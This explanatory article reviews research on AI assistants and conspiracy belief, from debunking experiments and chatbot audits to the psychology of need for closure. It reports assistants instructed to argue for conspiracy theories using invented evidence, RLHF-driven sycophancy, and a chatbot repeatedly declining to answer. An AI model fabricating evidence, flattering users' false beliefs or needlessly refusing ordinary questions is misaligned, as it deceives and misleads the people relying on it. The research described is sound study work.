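# Do AI assistants reduce or amplify conspiratorial explanation in their users?

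## Conspiracy theories, single-cause explanations and AI assistants

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are chatbots that companies offer to the public for questions and tasks. They run on large language models. Some people who ask them about an election, death, pandemic or war suspect that a hidden group arranged it. Since at least 2024, psychologists have run experiments on whether talking to an assistant weakens or strengthens such suspicions. The effect depends a good deal on the assistant's instructions and training.

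A gunman shot Charlie Kirk, an American conservative activist, dead at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025, and within days rumours spread that Israel's intelligence service was responsible or that the police were covering something up. If a user who had read some of these rumours asked an assistant who was really behind the killing, it might reply that investigators had at that point established that a single shot was fired from a rooftop, that a suspect was arrested after about 33 hours, and that the authorities had not yet disclosed a motive. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tried this kind of conversation six to eight days after the killing with Americans who suspected a plot, and the participants' confidence in the plot fell.

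The reply might instead argue for a conspiracy. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, instructed assistants to argue for a range of conspiracy theories. One participant began 49 per cent confident that the government controls people's behaviour with "chemtrails", chemicals that aircraft supposedly spray. That confidence rose to 99 per cent in one conversation, then fell to 10 per cent after a second conversation that corrected the false claims.

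An assistant may also decline to discuss a conspiracy theory, which gives the user little reason to believe it more or less. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) report asking seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories in late 2024. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash returned a stock message instead of an answer 36 times.

### Plots and single causes

A conspiracy theory is a claim that two or more actors secretly coordinated to bring about an outcome of public interest. The public interest requirement excludes conspiracies that researchers don't study, such as friends planning a surprise birthday party, an example from Douglas and Sutton's *What Are Conspiracy Theories?* (2023).

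Under this definition, a conspiracy theory can be true. President Richard Nixon and his aides, for example, secretly coordinated to hide their side's part in the 1972 Watergate burglary. Douglas and Sutton still hold that conspiracy theories, taken together, are false more often than other beliefs, because a secret plot leaves less evidence than a public decision and each extra conspirator could reveal it. Nera and Schöpfer (2023), in *What is so special about conspiracy theories?*, prefer a definition that doesn't depend on whether the theory is true or false. They define a conspiracy theory as a claim that some group is pervasively lying to the public to pursue a harmful, self-serving agenda.

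Costello, Pelrine and their co-authors ran an automated fact-check on the theories their participants had named. It classed 91 per cent as false and 2 per cent as true, so talking someone out of one of those theories nearly always makes that person's beliefs more accurate. A fall in belief is weaker evidence of greater accuracy when the event is only a week old, because investigators have not finished and a real plot could still come to light.

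Conspiratorial explanation attributes an event to a secret plot, whether or not the evidence supports one. A single-cause explanation attributes an event that had several causes to just one of them. "One bad regulator caused the crash" is a single-cause explanation with no plot in it. The regulator may well have contributed, but the mistake is to treat the regulator as the only cause and leave out the reckless lending and borrowed money that were also necessary.

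Many conspiracy theories are complicated. QAnon followers believe that an anonymous insider and Donald Trump are working in secret against a Satanic cabal of Democrats, while a "Deep State" tries to stop them. Theories can also grow more complicated with time. *Charlie Kirk's assassination, one year later* (Putterman, 2026) describes how the chaotic rumours of the first days turned into complex, unfounded narratives, many of them from people who shared Kirk's politics.

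Conspiracy theories and single-cause explanations overlap when someone attributes an event entirely to one hidden agent. After the attempt on Trump's life at Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024, for example, early reports described a 20-year-old gunman with no clear motive, failures to control access to a rooftop, and poor coordination between the Secret Service and the local police. Each of these contributed, and no one person intended the combination. Within a week, half of a representative American sample had heard that the event was staged, and 11 per cent believed it; 38 per cent had heard that Democratic operatives planned it, and 12 per cent believed that. In both theories, the security failures are part of one plan. Douglas and Sutton, following the philosopher Karl Popper, treat this as a general feature of conspiracy theories, which explain events by what a few people intended and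 so can draw attention away from faults in the system.

A user can stop believing in a conspiracy but still attribute an event to a single cause. For example, someone who no longer believes that operatives planned the Butler shooting might decide that one incompetent official explains all of it. The experiments mostly measure how strongly people believe in a plot, so this change would count as a success. Researchers study the wish for one definite answer separately, as the need for closure.

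### What shapes an assistant's reply

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. The text includes both the official inquiry into President Kennedy's assassination and sixty years of books and forum posts about a second shooter. FitzGerald and colleagues note that separating expert history from amateur speculation is almost impossible at this stage of training. Developers then train the model further to give more helpful answers and fewer harmful ones, but the associations from the first stage remain.

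A model's training text also stops at some date, and the model has no information about later events unless someone supplies it. For the Kirk experiment, the researchers put a summary of the press reports in the model's instructions and let it search the web to check facts. In 34 conversations, it still wrongly told the participant that Kirk had not been murdered. According to Gulfshore Business, the X account of the chatbot Perplexity made a similar error the day after the shooting, stating that Kirk was "still alive".

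Those instructions sit in the system prompt, text that the company or researcher running an assistant places before the conversation and that the user does not normally see. In the Kirk experiment, the prompt instructed the model to persuade users to stop believing conspiracy theories about the killing, to make the strongest case it could, and not to be "obsequious or sycophantic". In a debunking conversation, the assistant is instructed to argue against a conspiracy theory, while in a promoting conversation, which the researchers call "bunking", it is instructed to argue for one. In three of their four promotion studies, Costello, Pelrine and their co-authors gave the two groups prompts that differed only in which side to argue, and both prompts allowed the assistant to invent evidence. With the same underlying model, belief went up in one group and down in the other. Asking what "AI" does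 to conspiracy beliefs therefore makes little sense without saying what the prompt contained.

In ordinary use, an assistant has no instruction to argue for or against the user's theory, so its training has more influence on how it responds. One part of that training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. The developer then adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

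Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. It can arise in training because people tend to like answers that agree with them. If raters' choices favour agreement, even slightly, the reward model can learn what *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls an "agreement is good" heuristic. Further training against that reward can then make the language model more agreeable than the raters wanted.

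An invented example gives the arithmetic. Say that raters prefer an agreeing answer to an accurate one in 55 comparisons out of 100, and that before this stage the model gives each kind of answer half the time. In the standard mathematics of RLHF, the odds that the trained model agrees are then

(55/45)^k,

where k stands for how hard the training pushes towards a high reward. With k = 1 the model agrees 55 per cent of the time. With k = 10 the odds are about 7.4 to 1, and it agrees 88 per cent of the time. The raters' taste is the same in both cases.

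*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues in which people chose sycophantic answers over correct ones at significant rates. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on quarrels between people, with 1,604 participants in all. In both, participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher than that of replies that did not simply take their side. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments did not test conspiracy theories, but a developer who trains on user ratings has the same incentive to favour sycophantic replies there.

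*Via Negativa* goes further, arguing that no amount of comparison data can remove the problem, because a choice between two answers cannot separate "better" from "more agreeable". This argument concerns the form of the data, and nobody has measured whether it holds. Developers also have other ways to change a model's behaviour. Cheng and colleagues built a version of their assistant that endorsed users' actions much less often than commercial models do.

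### How to read the results

Most of the experiments use the same measure. A participant describes a conspiracy theory and why they find it credible, and a language model condenses this into a short statement. The participant then rates their confidence that the statement is true, from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). They repeat this rating, called the belief score, after the conversation, and the researchers measure the change. A participant whose score falls from 70 to 62 is less sure but still, on balance, believes the statement.

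A fall in someone's rating after a conversation does not prove that the conversation caused it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, analysed only people who scored 50 or more at the start, because they wanted to study believers. But someone whose rating drifts between 40 and 60 would be included if they answered 58 that day and excluded if they answered 43. The second ratings of those included will therefore tend to be lower than their first, even if nothing happens in between. This is called regression to the mean.

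Researchers correct for this by randomly assigning some participants to a control group, which talks to the assistant about an unrelated subject, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. The control group's ratings fluctuate just as much for reasons other than debunking. If ratings fall by 9 points in the debunking group and 2 in the control group, the debunking accounts for 7 points of the drop.

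The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. In the Kirk experiment, the debunking group ended about 7.5 points below people who had chatted about pets and about 6.5 points below people who had read a static list of facts. The comparison with the pet chat tests whether the debunking conversation lowers belief at all, while the comparison with the list is more demanding because it measures what a conversation adds beyond the facts.

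The promotion experiments had no such control group. Costello and colleagues justify this by pointing to earlier studies in which control participants hardly changed. They also assigned people at random to debunking or promoting, so any drift in the ratings should affect both groups alike and cannot explain why ratings rose in one group and fell in the other. Drift could still make one effect look slightly larger than it was and the other slightly smaller.

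Researchers also report a standardised effect size, d, so that they can compare results from different scales:

d = difference in average score ÷ standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. In the Kirk experiment, the difference was about 7.5 points and d was 0.37, which implies a standard deviation of about 20 (7.5 ÷ 20 ≈ 0.37). By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

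A large d can come from a narrow sample, though, so it is safer to read it together with the change in points. In the first promotion study, the debunking conversations lowered belief by 12.1 points, with a standardised effect of 1.06 (measured as g, which is d with a small correction for sample size). The fall in points is 1.6 times as large as in the Kirk experiment, but the standardised effect is nearly three times as large, because this study admitted only people who scored between 25 and 75 and so had a standard deviation of about 11. If its scores had spread as widely as in the Kirk experiment, the same 12.1 points would have given an effect of about 0.6. The two point figures also measure different things, since the 12.1 is a before-and-after change and the Kirk experiment's 7.5 is a gap between two groups.

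### Three questions about assistants and belief

The randomised experiments directly show how an assistant can change belief in conspiracy theories when instructed to argue for or against them, but not how often people encounter an assistant with such instructions.

Evidence on how assistants respond by default comes from audits, in which researchers or journalists put ordinary questions to commercial products and grade the replies. FitzGerald and colleagues asked both neutral questions ("Who killed JFK?") and leading ones ("Why did the CIA kill JFK?"). The chatbots countered the theory with facts in 73 per cent of replies to neutral questions and 78 per cent of replies to leading ones. A sycophantic assistant would probably have countered it less often when the question assumed it was true. However, the researchers did not test longer conversations, in which a user can keep pressing, and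 the models date from 2024.

Two audits from August 2026 had different results. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, found that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from multiple models when it asked about fake content and false claims circulating online. Both results can be right because the audits covered different claims. Such audits also cover only the replies, and a user may read an accurate reply and still believe a false claim as strongly as before.

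Participants in the Kirk and Trump experiments talked for about seven minutes on a subject the researchers had set. Outside the laboratory, users decide for themselves whether to raise a suspicion, which assistant to ask and when to stop, and some return to the same suspicion for weeks. Costello and colleagues concede that getting people to discuss conspiracy theories with an AI is "a substantial challenge". The evidence on long, voluntary use comes largely from chat records, surveys and individual cases, without random assignment. People who already hold a false belief strongly may seek out long conversations about it, so a link between heavy use and strong belief does not by itself show which came first.

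## Why people look for one cause

People who ask who was really behind a shooting usually want a name or a motive, and a reply that lists several failures can feel like no answer. The best-known psychological explanation is that they dislike not knowing, but that dislike is only weakly correlated with belief in conspiracy theories. Experiments on how people reason about causes account for some of the remaining appeal of a single cause.

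### The need for closure

*Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) defines the need for closure as a desire for definite knowledge on some issue, rather than for any particular answer. Someone with a strong need for closure would accept either "the election was rigged" or "it was fair", as long as that ended the matter, whereas someone who hopes to hear that the other party rigged it wants one specific conclusion. People differ in how strong this need usually is, and circumstances such as time pressure can raise it in anyone.

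The need for closure works through two tendencies. "Seizing" is the urge to reach an answer as soon as possible, and "freezing" is the urge to keep it for as long as possible. Suppose a passenger plane crashes and the first report someone reads blames a bomb. If they seize on the report, they treat the question as answered before investigators have reached the wreckage. If they then freeze on it, they discount the investigators' later finding of a cracked engine part. If the first report had blamed the engine, the same person would have seized on that explanation, and a later rumour about a bomb would have been unlikely to change their mind. The theory therefore predicts belief in a plot only where the plot is the early, clear answer.

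*Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* (Webster and Kruglanski, 1994) introduced a questionnaire to measure how strongly a person usually needs closure. It covers preference for order, desire for predictability, decisiveness, discomfort with ambiguity and closed-mindedness. In one version, the *Attitude, Belief and Experience Survey*, respondents rate 47 statements, including "I dislike unpredictable situations". The score is the sum of 42 ratings, with the ratings reversed for statements that indicate a low need for closure, such as disliking the routine parts of one's work. The other five statements are used to identify people who are trying to look good. Researchers exclude anyone who agrees too strongly with these statements, for example by claiming never to have hurt another person's feelings.

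Kossowska (2003), in *Różnice indywidualne w potrzebie poznawczego domknięcia*, tested the need for cognitive closure scale on 340 students and 374 other adults and found that four of its five aspects reflected one underlying tendency, while decisiveness seemed to be independent. Two people can therefore get the same total score even if one decides quickly and the other hates ambiguity but struggles to decide.

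People with a strong need for closure may work hard to reach a definite answer, though this need is also easily mistaken for laziness. *Unraveling Uncertainty* (Kossowska, Szumowska and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which participants worked through up to 25 reasoning problems. After six problems, they could press a button to declare that they had reached their goal. With the button available, people with a higher need for closure tended to put in less effort and score worse. Without it, they tended to work harder and score better. Kossowska and colleagues conclude that such people want certainty and take the easy route only when one is available. By the same logic, someone who badly wants a definite answer about a shooting might read about it for weeks.

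### When the need for closure favours a plot

In *Addicted to answers*, Marchlewska, Cichocka and Kossowska (2017) tested whether people with a strong need for closure adopt a conspiracy theory they are shown. They recruited 245 Polish internet users, measured their need for closure with a 15-statement questionnaire, and had them read a mock news article about European Union funding for Syrian and Eritrean refugees in Poland. Below the article, 118 participants saw reader comments claiming that the EU was sending refugees to cause chaos and gain power over the country. The other 127 saw comments approving of the scheme. Everyone then rated six statements about the EU's motives from 1 to 6.

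Among participants who saw the conspiratorial comments, belief in the plot was 0.97 points higher for each extra point on the six-point closure scale. A full point is a large difference between people on that scale, and a more typical difference of one standard deviation went with about half a point more belief. Among participants who saw the approving comments, the slope was 0.29, which was not significantly different from zero. The difference between the two slopes was barely significant (p = .046). If closure had the same relationship to belief in both groups, chance would produce a difference at least that large in about one experiment in 22.

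The conspiratorial comments did not raise average belief by themselves, and they seem to have mattered mainly to people who wanted an answer. However, the other group's comments defended the EU scheme, so those participants had a harmless explanation available. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of offering a conspiratorial explanation from the effect of withholding a harmless one.

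The second experiment addressed this more directly by varying whether an official explanation existed. Its 455 participants, again Polish internet users, read about one of two real air disasters. Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 had disappeared in March 2014 with 239 people on board, and nobody knew why. A Germanwings airliner had crashed in the Alps in March 2015, killing all 150 people on board, and the authorities had announced that the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, crashed it deliberately. Comments below the article either blamed Russia or expressed sadness and disbelief. Blaming Russia was familiar to these readers because many Poles suspect it of causing the 2010 Smolensk crash that killed their president.

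Among people who saw comments blaming Russia for the unexplained disappearance, belief in a plot was 0.39 points higher for each additional point of need for closure. Among those who saw Russia blamed for the explained crash, it was 0.44 points lower. People who wanted closure apparently accepted the plot when they had no other explanation and rejected it when they already had one. When the comments did not mention a plot, need for closure made no detectable difference to how people judged either event.

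This result fits the theory of seizing and freezing well, but the statistical evidence for it is fragile. The slope for MH370 missed the usual significance threshold (p = .08), and Marchlewska and colleagues advise caution about it. The test of the whole pattern gave p = .03 after they removed two participants with extreme scores, and p = .056 with those two included. They also call the effects small. Whether the crash had an explanation mattered more than the reader's need for closure. Average belief in a plot was 0.65 points higher for MH370 (2.80) than for Germanwings (2.15), while a typical difference in need for closure shifted belief by about a quarter of a point.

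The official account of the Germanwings crash also attributed it to a single person. That account was correct but incomplete, as French investigators later also cited unclear rules on when a doctor may break a pilot's confidentiality to protect the public. The questions in this experiment were only about secret groups, so the results could not show whether people with a strong need for closure preferred one cause to several.

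An earlier study, *Beliefs in conspiracy theories and the need for cognitive closure* (Leman and Cinnirella, 2013), gave questionnaires to 30 students in London and found a correlation of −.05 between need for closure and belief in well-known conspiracy theories. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. With only 30 people, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about −.40 and .32, so the result is compatible with no link or with a fairly strong one in either direction.

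Their second study tried to lower the need for closure instead of measuring it. They asked 86 students to judge whether a conspiracy caused a fictional president's death in a plane crash, then gave them evidence for or against one. Some students read that five people in the class would have to stand up and justify their judgement to about 80 others, because earlier research had found that having to justify a decision lowers the need for closure. Among students who did not read this, those who already believed in real conspiracy theories rated the fictional plot as more likely than non-believers did, but the two groups gave similar ratings when they knew they might have to justify their judgement.

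This suggests that people rely less on their existing beliefs when they have a reason to examine the evidence. It is weaker evidence about the need for closure, because Leman and Cinnirella did not check that the warning had lowered it. Believers may have been more careful about what they wrote down because they might have to defend a conspiracy theory in front of a lecture hall. The main prediction, that students with a lowered need for closure would respond more strongly to the evidence, also failed.

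### How strong the link is

*The Conspiratorial Mind*, a meta-analysis by Bowes, Costello and Tasimi (2023), pooled the results of 170 studies of the motives and personality traits that go with belief in conspiracy theories. Thirteen of those studies, with 11,583 participants, measured the need for closure. Its correlation with belief was weak, at .10 (95 per cent confidence interval .05 to .15), so need for closure accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in belief (.10 squared).

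The table shows that figure beside others from the same meta-analysis. Its last column converts each correlation into the chance that someone in the upper half of the population on a trait is also in the upper half for belief in conspiracy theories. If the trait and the belief were unrelated, this chance would be 50 per cent. The conversion assumes, for simplicity, that scores follow a bell curve.

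| Trait | Correlation with conspiracy belief | Participants | Chance of being in the upper half for belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for closure | .10 | 11,583 | 53% |
| Feeling less in control | .17 | 7,128 | 55% |
| Intolerance of ambiguity | .25 | 1,818 | 58% |
| Low trust | .26 | 67,236 | 58% |
| Seeing the world as dangerous | .39 | 3,613 | 63% |
| Seeing other groups as a threat | .56 | 2,500 | 69% |

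Intolerance of ambiguity means feeling distressed by vague or open-ended information. It resembles one of the five aspects of need for closure, yet its correlation is more than twice as large. Discomfort with ambiguity may matter while a liking for order and routine does not, and combining them in one score may hide the difference. However, only five studies measured intolerance of ambiguity, and the confidence interval runs from .09 to .40.

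Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2024), in *Reasons to Believe*, combined 279 studies and found an even lower correlation of .05 for the need for closure and the need for structure, grouped together. The interval, from −.07 to .17, includes zero. This estimate came from a model that included all the motives. When they analysed structure and closure alone, the correlation was .09, close to the result from Bowes and colleagues. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of some results to reach print more easily than others, raised the estimate to .14. Such corrections are unreliable when studies differ as much as these do, but even .14 would be a small correlation.

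*Need for cognitive closure, political trust, and belief in conspiracy theories* (Jedinger and Masch, 2025) is probably the most informative single study, because it used a random sample of German adults, while many earlier studies used small groups of volunteers. Its 2,883 participants answered a five-statement version of the closure questionnaire in the winter of 2018–19, a year before the pandemic. In the late summer and autumn of 2020, they rated three conspiracy theories about the coronavirus, including the claim that secret government laboratories had developed it as a weapon. The correlation between need for closure and belief in these theories was .12. Short questionnaires measure a trait imprecisely, which makes correlations look smaller than they are, but a standard correction would raise this one only to about .16.

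Political trust predicted belief much better than need for closure did. Both were measured before the pandemic. After adjustment for age, education, income, political leaning and other characteristics, people one standard deviation higher in need for closure scored about 0.12 points higher on a seven-point scale of belief, while people one standard deviation higher in political trust scored about half a point lower.

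Averages like these could hide two opposite effects. If a need for closure raises belief in a plot when no good explanation exists and lowers it when one does, as in the experiment with the two air disasters, then pooling both situations will give a number near zero. The overall correlation in that experiment was .02. Jedinger and Masch looked for a similar reversal, predicting in advance that a need for closure would push people who distrusted politicians towards conspiracy theories and people who trusted them towards the official account. They found instead that it had the same small relationship with belief at every level of trust. Trust is only a rough substitute for having a clear explanation, and in 2020 scientists themselves were uncertain about a good deal, but this sample was far larger than the Polish one.

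### Big events and big causes

People can also come to believe in a conspiracy because other explanations seem too small for the event. A conspiracy of powerful people seems a more fitting cause for the death of a president than a lone gunman does. *The psychology of conspiracy theories* (Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka, 2017) notes that belief in conspiracy theories appears to be stronger when an event is large or significant and mundane explanations leave people dissatisfied.

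Patrick Leman and Marco Cinnirella tested this in an earlier paper, *A major event has a major cause* (2007). Participants read about an attempt to assassinate a fictional president, who died in some versions and survived in others. Participants were more inclined to suspect a conspiracy when he died, although the versions otherwise gave similar evidence about who was responsible.

This is not necessarily an error. Clark McCauley and Susan Jacques had argued in *The popularity of conspiracy theories of presidential assassination* (1979) that a group of plotters may be more likely to succeed than one person acting alone, in which case a death really is some evidence of a plot. Suppose that conspirators are behind 10 per cent of attempts and succeed 60 per cent of the time, while lone attackers succeed 20 per cent of the time. These figures are invented. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a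 conspiracy after a death is

(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 25 per cent.

After a failed attempt, the same calculation gives about 5 per cent. Someone who suspects a plot more readily when the president dies could therefore be reasoning sensibly.

To show a bias, researchers need a consequence that carries no information about the cause. In *Consequence-Cause Matching* (2012), Robyn LeBoeuf and Michael Norton had participants consider a computer crash that had either serious or minor consequences for its owner. People were more inclined to blame a widespread virus when the crash led to the loss of a job, and something minor, such as a faulty cooling fan, when the same crash did little harm. An employer's later decision cannot affect what broke the computer, so the size of the outcome should have made no difference.

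The computer experiment involves no secret plot, so it is useful for understanding why people look for a single cause more generally. People who expect a large effect to have a large cause will tend to overlook the possibility that several small causes produced it together. At Butler, for instance, an unguarded rooftop and poor communication between police forces each seem too minor to explain the near-killing of a presidential candidate.

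In *When consequence size predicts belief in conspiracy theories* (2014), Jan-Willem van Prooijen and Eric van Dijk found that more harmful outcomes increased belief in a plot mainly among participants who took the perspective of the people affected. This could help explain why a death prompts more suspicion among the victim's admirers than among strangers, though the experiments used unfamiliar events, not the deaths of people participants already admired.

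### Causes that outlast their correction

People may keep reasoning from a cause they have accepted even after learning that it was false. In *Sources of the continued influence effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had participants read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. One report mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later correction stated that the closet had been empty. Many participants still drew on the paint and gas when they answered questions such as why the fire had been so intense.

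One possible explanation was that readers had drawn too many conclusions from the false report to trace and revise them all. Johnson and Seifert tested this by giving some participants the correction immediately after the false report, before they had much chance to draw conclusions from it. These participants relied on the paint and gas just as often as those who read the correction later.

Johnson and Seifert then found that the paint and gas influenced people's answers only when the story gave them a causal role, so merely having the materials in mind did not explain the effect. When the correction came with another possible cause, evidence of arson, participants relied on the paint and gas much less. Johnson and Seifert concluded that a bare correction leaves a gap in the reader's account of what happened. The reader knows that the fire was intense and has no other explanation for it,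 so they keep using the discredited one.

In later experiments, Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang (2010) gave participants a detailed warning that people tend to go on using information after it has been corrected (*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*). The warning reduced participants' reliance on the corrected information. Adding an alternative explanation reduced it further but did not eliminate it.

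Corrections do not entirely undo misinformation, but the effect that remains is small on average. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining effect equivalent to a correlation of about .05. Corrections worked less well when people had met the false claim several times or had heard it from a source they found credible. Both conditions are common among people who follow a conspiracy theory online.

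Some participants may also keep using a retracted cause because they do not believe the retraction. Aimee O'Rear and Gabriel Radvansky (2020) found in *Failure to accept retractions* that this accounts for part of the effect. A reader who thinks the fire service is covering something up has a reason to keep blaming the paint. Such distrust may matter more for conspiracy theories than for warehouse fires, because the people issuing the correction are often the ones under suspicion.

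Marchlewska's findings on two air disasters fit the idea of a hole in the account. Readers of the Germanwings article had another cause to replace the Russian plot, and readers of the MH370 article had none. In the fire experiments, however, the replacement was a single cause. The results do not show whether "a weak lock, a missed inspection and a dry summer" would fill the hole as well as "arson" does. The participants also had no stake in an invented warehouse, unlike people who have believed for decades that the CIA killed Kennedy.

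### Unmet needs or missing evidence

These findings bear on a larger disagreement about why people believe conspiracy theories. The review by Douglas and colleagues gives what can be called the needs account, in which people turn to conspiracy theories to satisfy psychological needs: to understand what is going on, to feel safe and in control, and to think well of themselves and their group. Biddlestone and colleagues found modest support for this account, with pooled correlations of .14 for motives related to understanding and .16 for each of the other two kinds.

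The strong form of the needs account predicts that facts will mostly fail to change conspiracy beliefs. If a man believes a shooting was a plot because that makes a frightening world seem controllable, a correct account of the bullet's path would not reduce his fear. We would expect him to find fault with the evidence or replace the theory with another that meets the same need.

The missing-evidence account makes the opposite prediction, that specific and accurate counterevidence should lower belief, even among people with strong psychological needs. It holds that many believers have seen detailed arguments for a theory but never a good reply to those arguments. For example, a person who thinks that jet fuel could not have brought down the World Trade Center may have heard many times that the theory is absurd, but never that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point.

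Leman and Cinnirella's experiment with the fictional president gives the missing-evidence account some support. Students marked their judgement on a 50-millimetre line, where a higher number meant a conspiracy was less likely. Evidence against a conspiracy moved the average from 21 to 32, and evidence in favour moved it from 22 to 13. These shifts were much larger than any effect of closure or existing belief, but about half of each shift had disappeared two hours later. The students had also never heard of this president, while the needs account concerns beliefs that people already hold and value.

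Questionnaires cannot show which of the two accounts is right, even with 100,000 respondents. A correlation between anxiety and conspiracy belief could arise because anxious people look for a plot, or because believing in a plot makes people anxious. Bowes and colleagues cite research that followed people over time and found that anxiety did not seem to come before conspiracy belief. Something else could also cause both. Living under a corrupt government, for example, might make people feel powerless and give them good reason to suspect officials.

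Experiments that try to create a psychological need have had limited success in raising conspiracy belief. Bowes and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of 15 studies, with 8,618 participants, in which researchers changed how much control people felt they had. The effect on conspiracy belief was close to zero (d = −.05) and not statistically significant. Across all the motives that Biddlestone and colleagues examined, effects in experiments were about half the size of the correlations in surveys. They had no experimental data on the need for structure and closure. These results weaken the needs account but don't refute it, because a short laboratory task may be too mild to imitate years of insecurity.

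The need for closure poses a further difficulty because both accounts predict that it should go with conspiracy belief. Someone who seizes on an early answer stops looking sooner and so meets less evidence against it. They would score high on both need for closure and conspiracy belief in a questionnaire, but the immediate reason for the belief could be that they never read the counterevidence. Low trust poses the same difficulty, since it may reflect a need for security or may simply lead people to avoid the sources that would have corrected them.

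Researchers can better distinguish the accounts by giving strong, specific counterevidence to people who already believe a conspiracy theory and checking whether any change lasts. A lasting drop in belief would be evidence against the strong form of the needs account. A weaker form could still be true, because a clear and detailed answer may change someone's mind partly by satisfying their wish for one.

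## Experiments in which an assistant argues against a conspiracy theory

People who share a conspiracy theory often believe it for different reasons. A leaflet about the Kennedy assassination can rebut the usual arguments for a second shooter without addressing the one that convinced a particular reader. A large language model can respond to whatever argument that reader gives, so researchers can use one to test the missing-evidence account against the needs account. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports two such experiments with American adults.

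### How the 2024 experiments worked

Each participant described a conspiracy theory and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, a model made by OpenAI, condensed the theory into one sentence, and the participant rated their belief in that sentence before and after the conversation. The model began the debunking conversation by replying to the participant's evidence, and the two continued for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average.

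The researchers instructed the model to "very effectively persuade" the participant to abandon the theory, using simple language. They also gave it the participant's reasons and first belief score. Its replies were often several hundred words long. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers randomly assigned about 40 per cent of them to a control group, which talked to the model about the American medical system, pets or firefighters.

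In the first experiment, in January 2024, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group. Participants had rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before naming one of their own, and the list might have suggested theories they did not much believe. The second experiment, in February and March, left out the list. It also blocked pasting to prevent participants from submitting text from another chatbot. The difference between the groups was 12.3 points.

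Average belief in the debunking group fell by 21 per cent of its starting level in the first experiment and 19 per cent in the second. Someone who began at 80 and changed by the average amount would end at about 64. In the first experiment, most of the debunking group still rated their theory at 50 or above after the conversation, but 27 per cent finished below 50, compared with 2 per cent of the control group.

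These effects are large for this field. Costello and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which other attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs had an average standardised effect of 0.16, compared with 1.15 and 0.79 in their own experiments. The comparison somewhat overstates the conversations' advantage, because the analysis of their experiments included only people who started at 50 or above, and the narrower spread of scores makes the standardised effects larger.

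### The 2026 correction

In 2026, *Science*, which had published the paper, attached an editorial expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem while the journal investigates. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the analysis had not followed the paper's stated rules for excluding participants, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The abstract also gave 2,190 participants, but the methods section described samples of 774 and 1,553, a total of 2,327.

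The researchers posted corrected data in September 2026, in an update to their archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The corrected samples contain 748 and 1,346 people. Across both samples, 2,044 people gave a belief score before and after the conversation. The archive's abstract still reports a fall in belief of about 20 per cent that lasted two months. The researchers had earlier told *Science* that the corrected results matched the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The more detailed figures published in 2024, including the 16.8 and 12.3 points, come from the uncorrected data and are best treated as approximate.

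### How far the change went

The researchers tested whether the effect lasted by asking participants in the first experiment to rate their belief in their theory again after ten days and after two months. Average belief in the debunking group hardly changed over that time. About a third of the participants did not return for the two-month survey, but even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been about 11 points (two thirds of 16.8).

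The conversations also slightly lowered belief in theories that participants had not discussed. Across the list of 15 well-known theories, excluding any that matched the participant's own, average belief fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Among listed theories that a participant had believed at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points in the debunking group and 3.3 points in the control group. The control group's drop is probably regression to the mean, since nobody in that group had heard an argument against any theory. After two months, the two groups were still 5.3 points apart.

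It is less clear whether anyone acted differently. People in the debunking group said they were more likely to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and more willing to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their intention to join a protest in support of the theory did not change significantly, although few had intended to protest in the first place. The researchers also tried to measure a real action by asking participants to sign a petition against their own theory. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the petitions, and many of them did not oppose the theory, so the researchers discarded the results. For example, one participant who thought the government was hiding aliens received a petition that called for more government transparency about aliens.

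Belief fell substantially and did not recover after the conversation, whereas the strong form of the needs account predicts either a very small drop or a recovery. Belief also fell for theories tied to people's politics, by 10.6 points for fraud in the 2020 presidential election and by 11.8 points for the coronavirus pandemic. As the missing-evidence account would lead us to expect, one participant who had discussed the Illuminati told the assistant that this was "the very first time I have gotten a response that made real, logical, sense".

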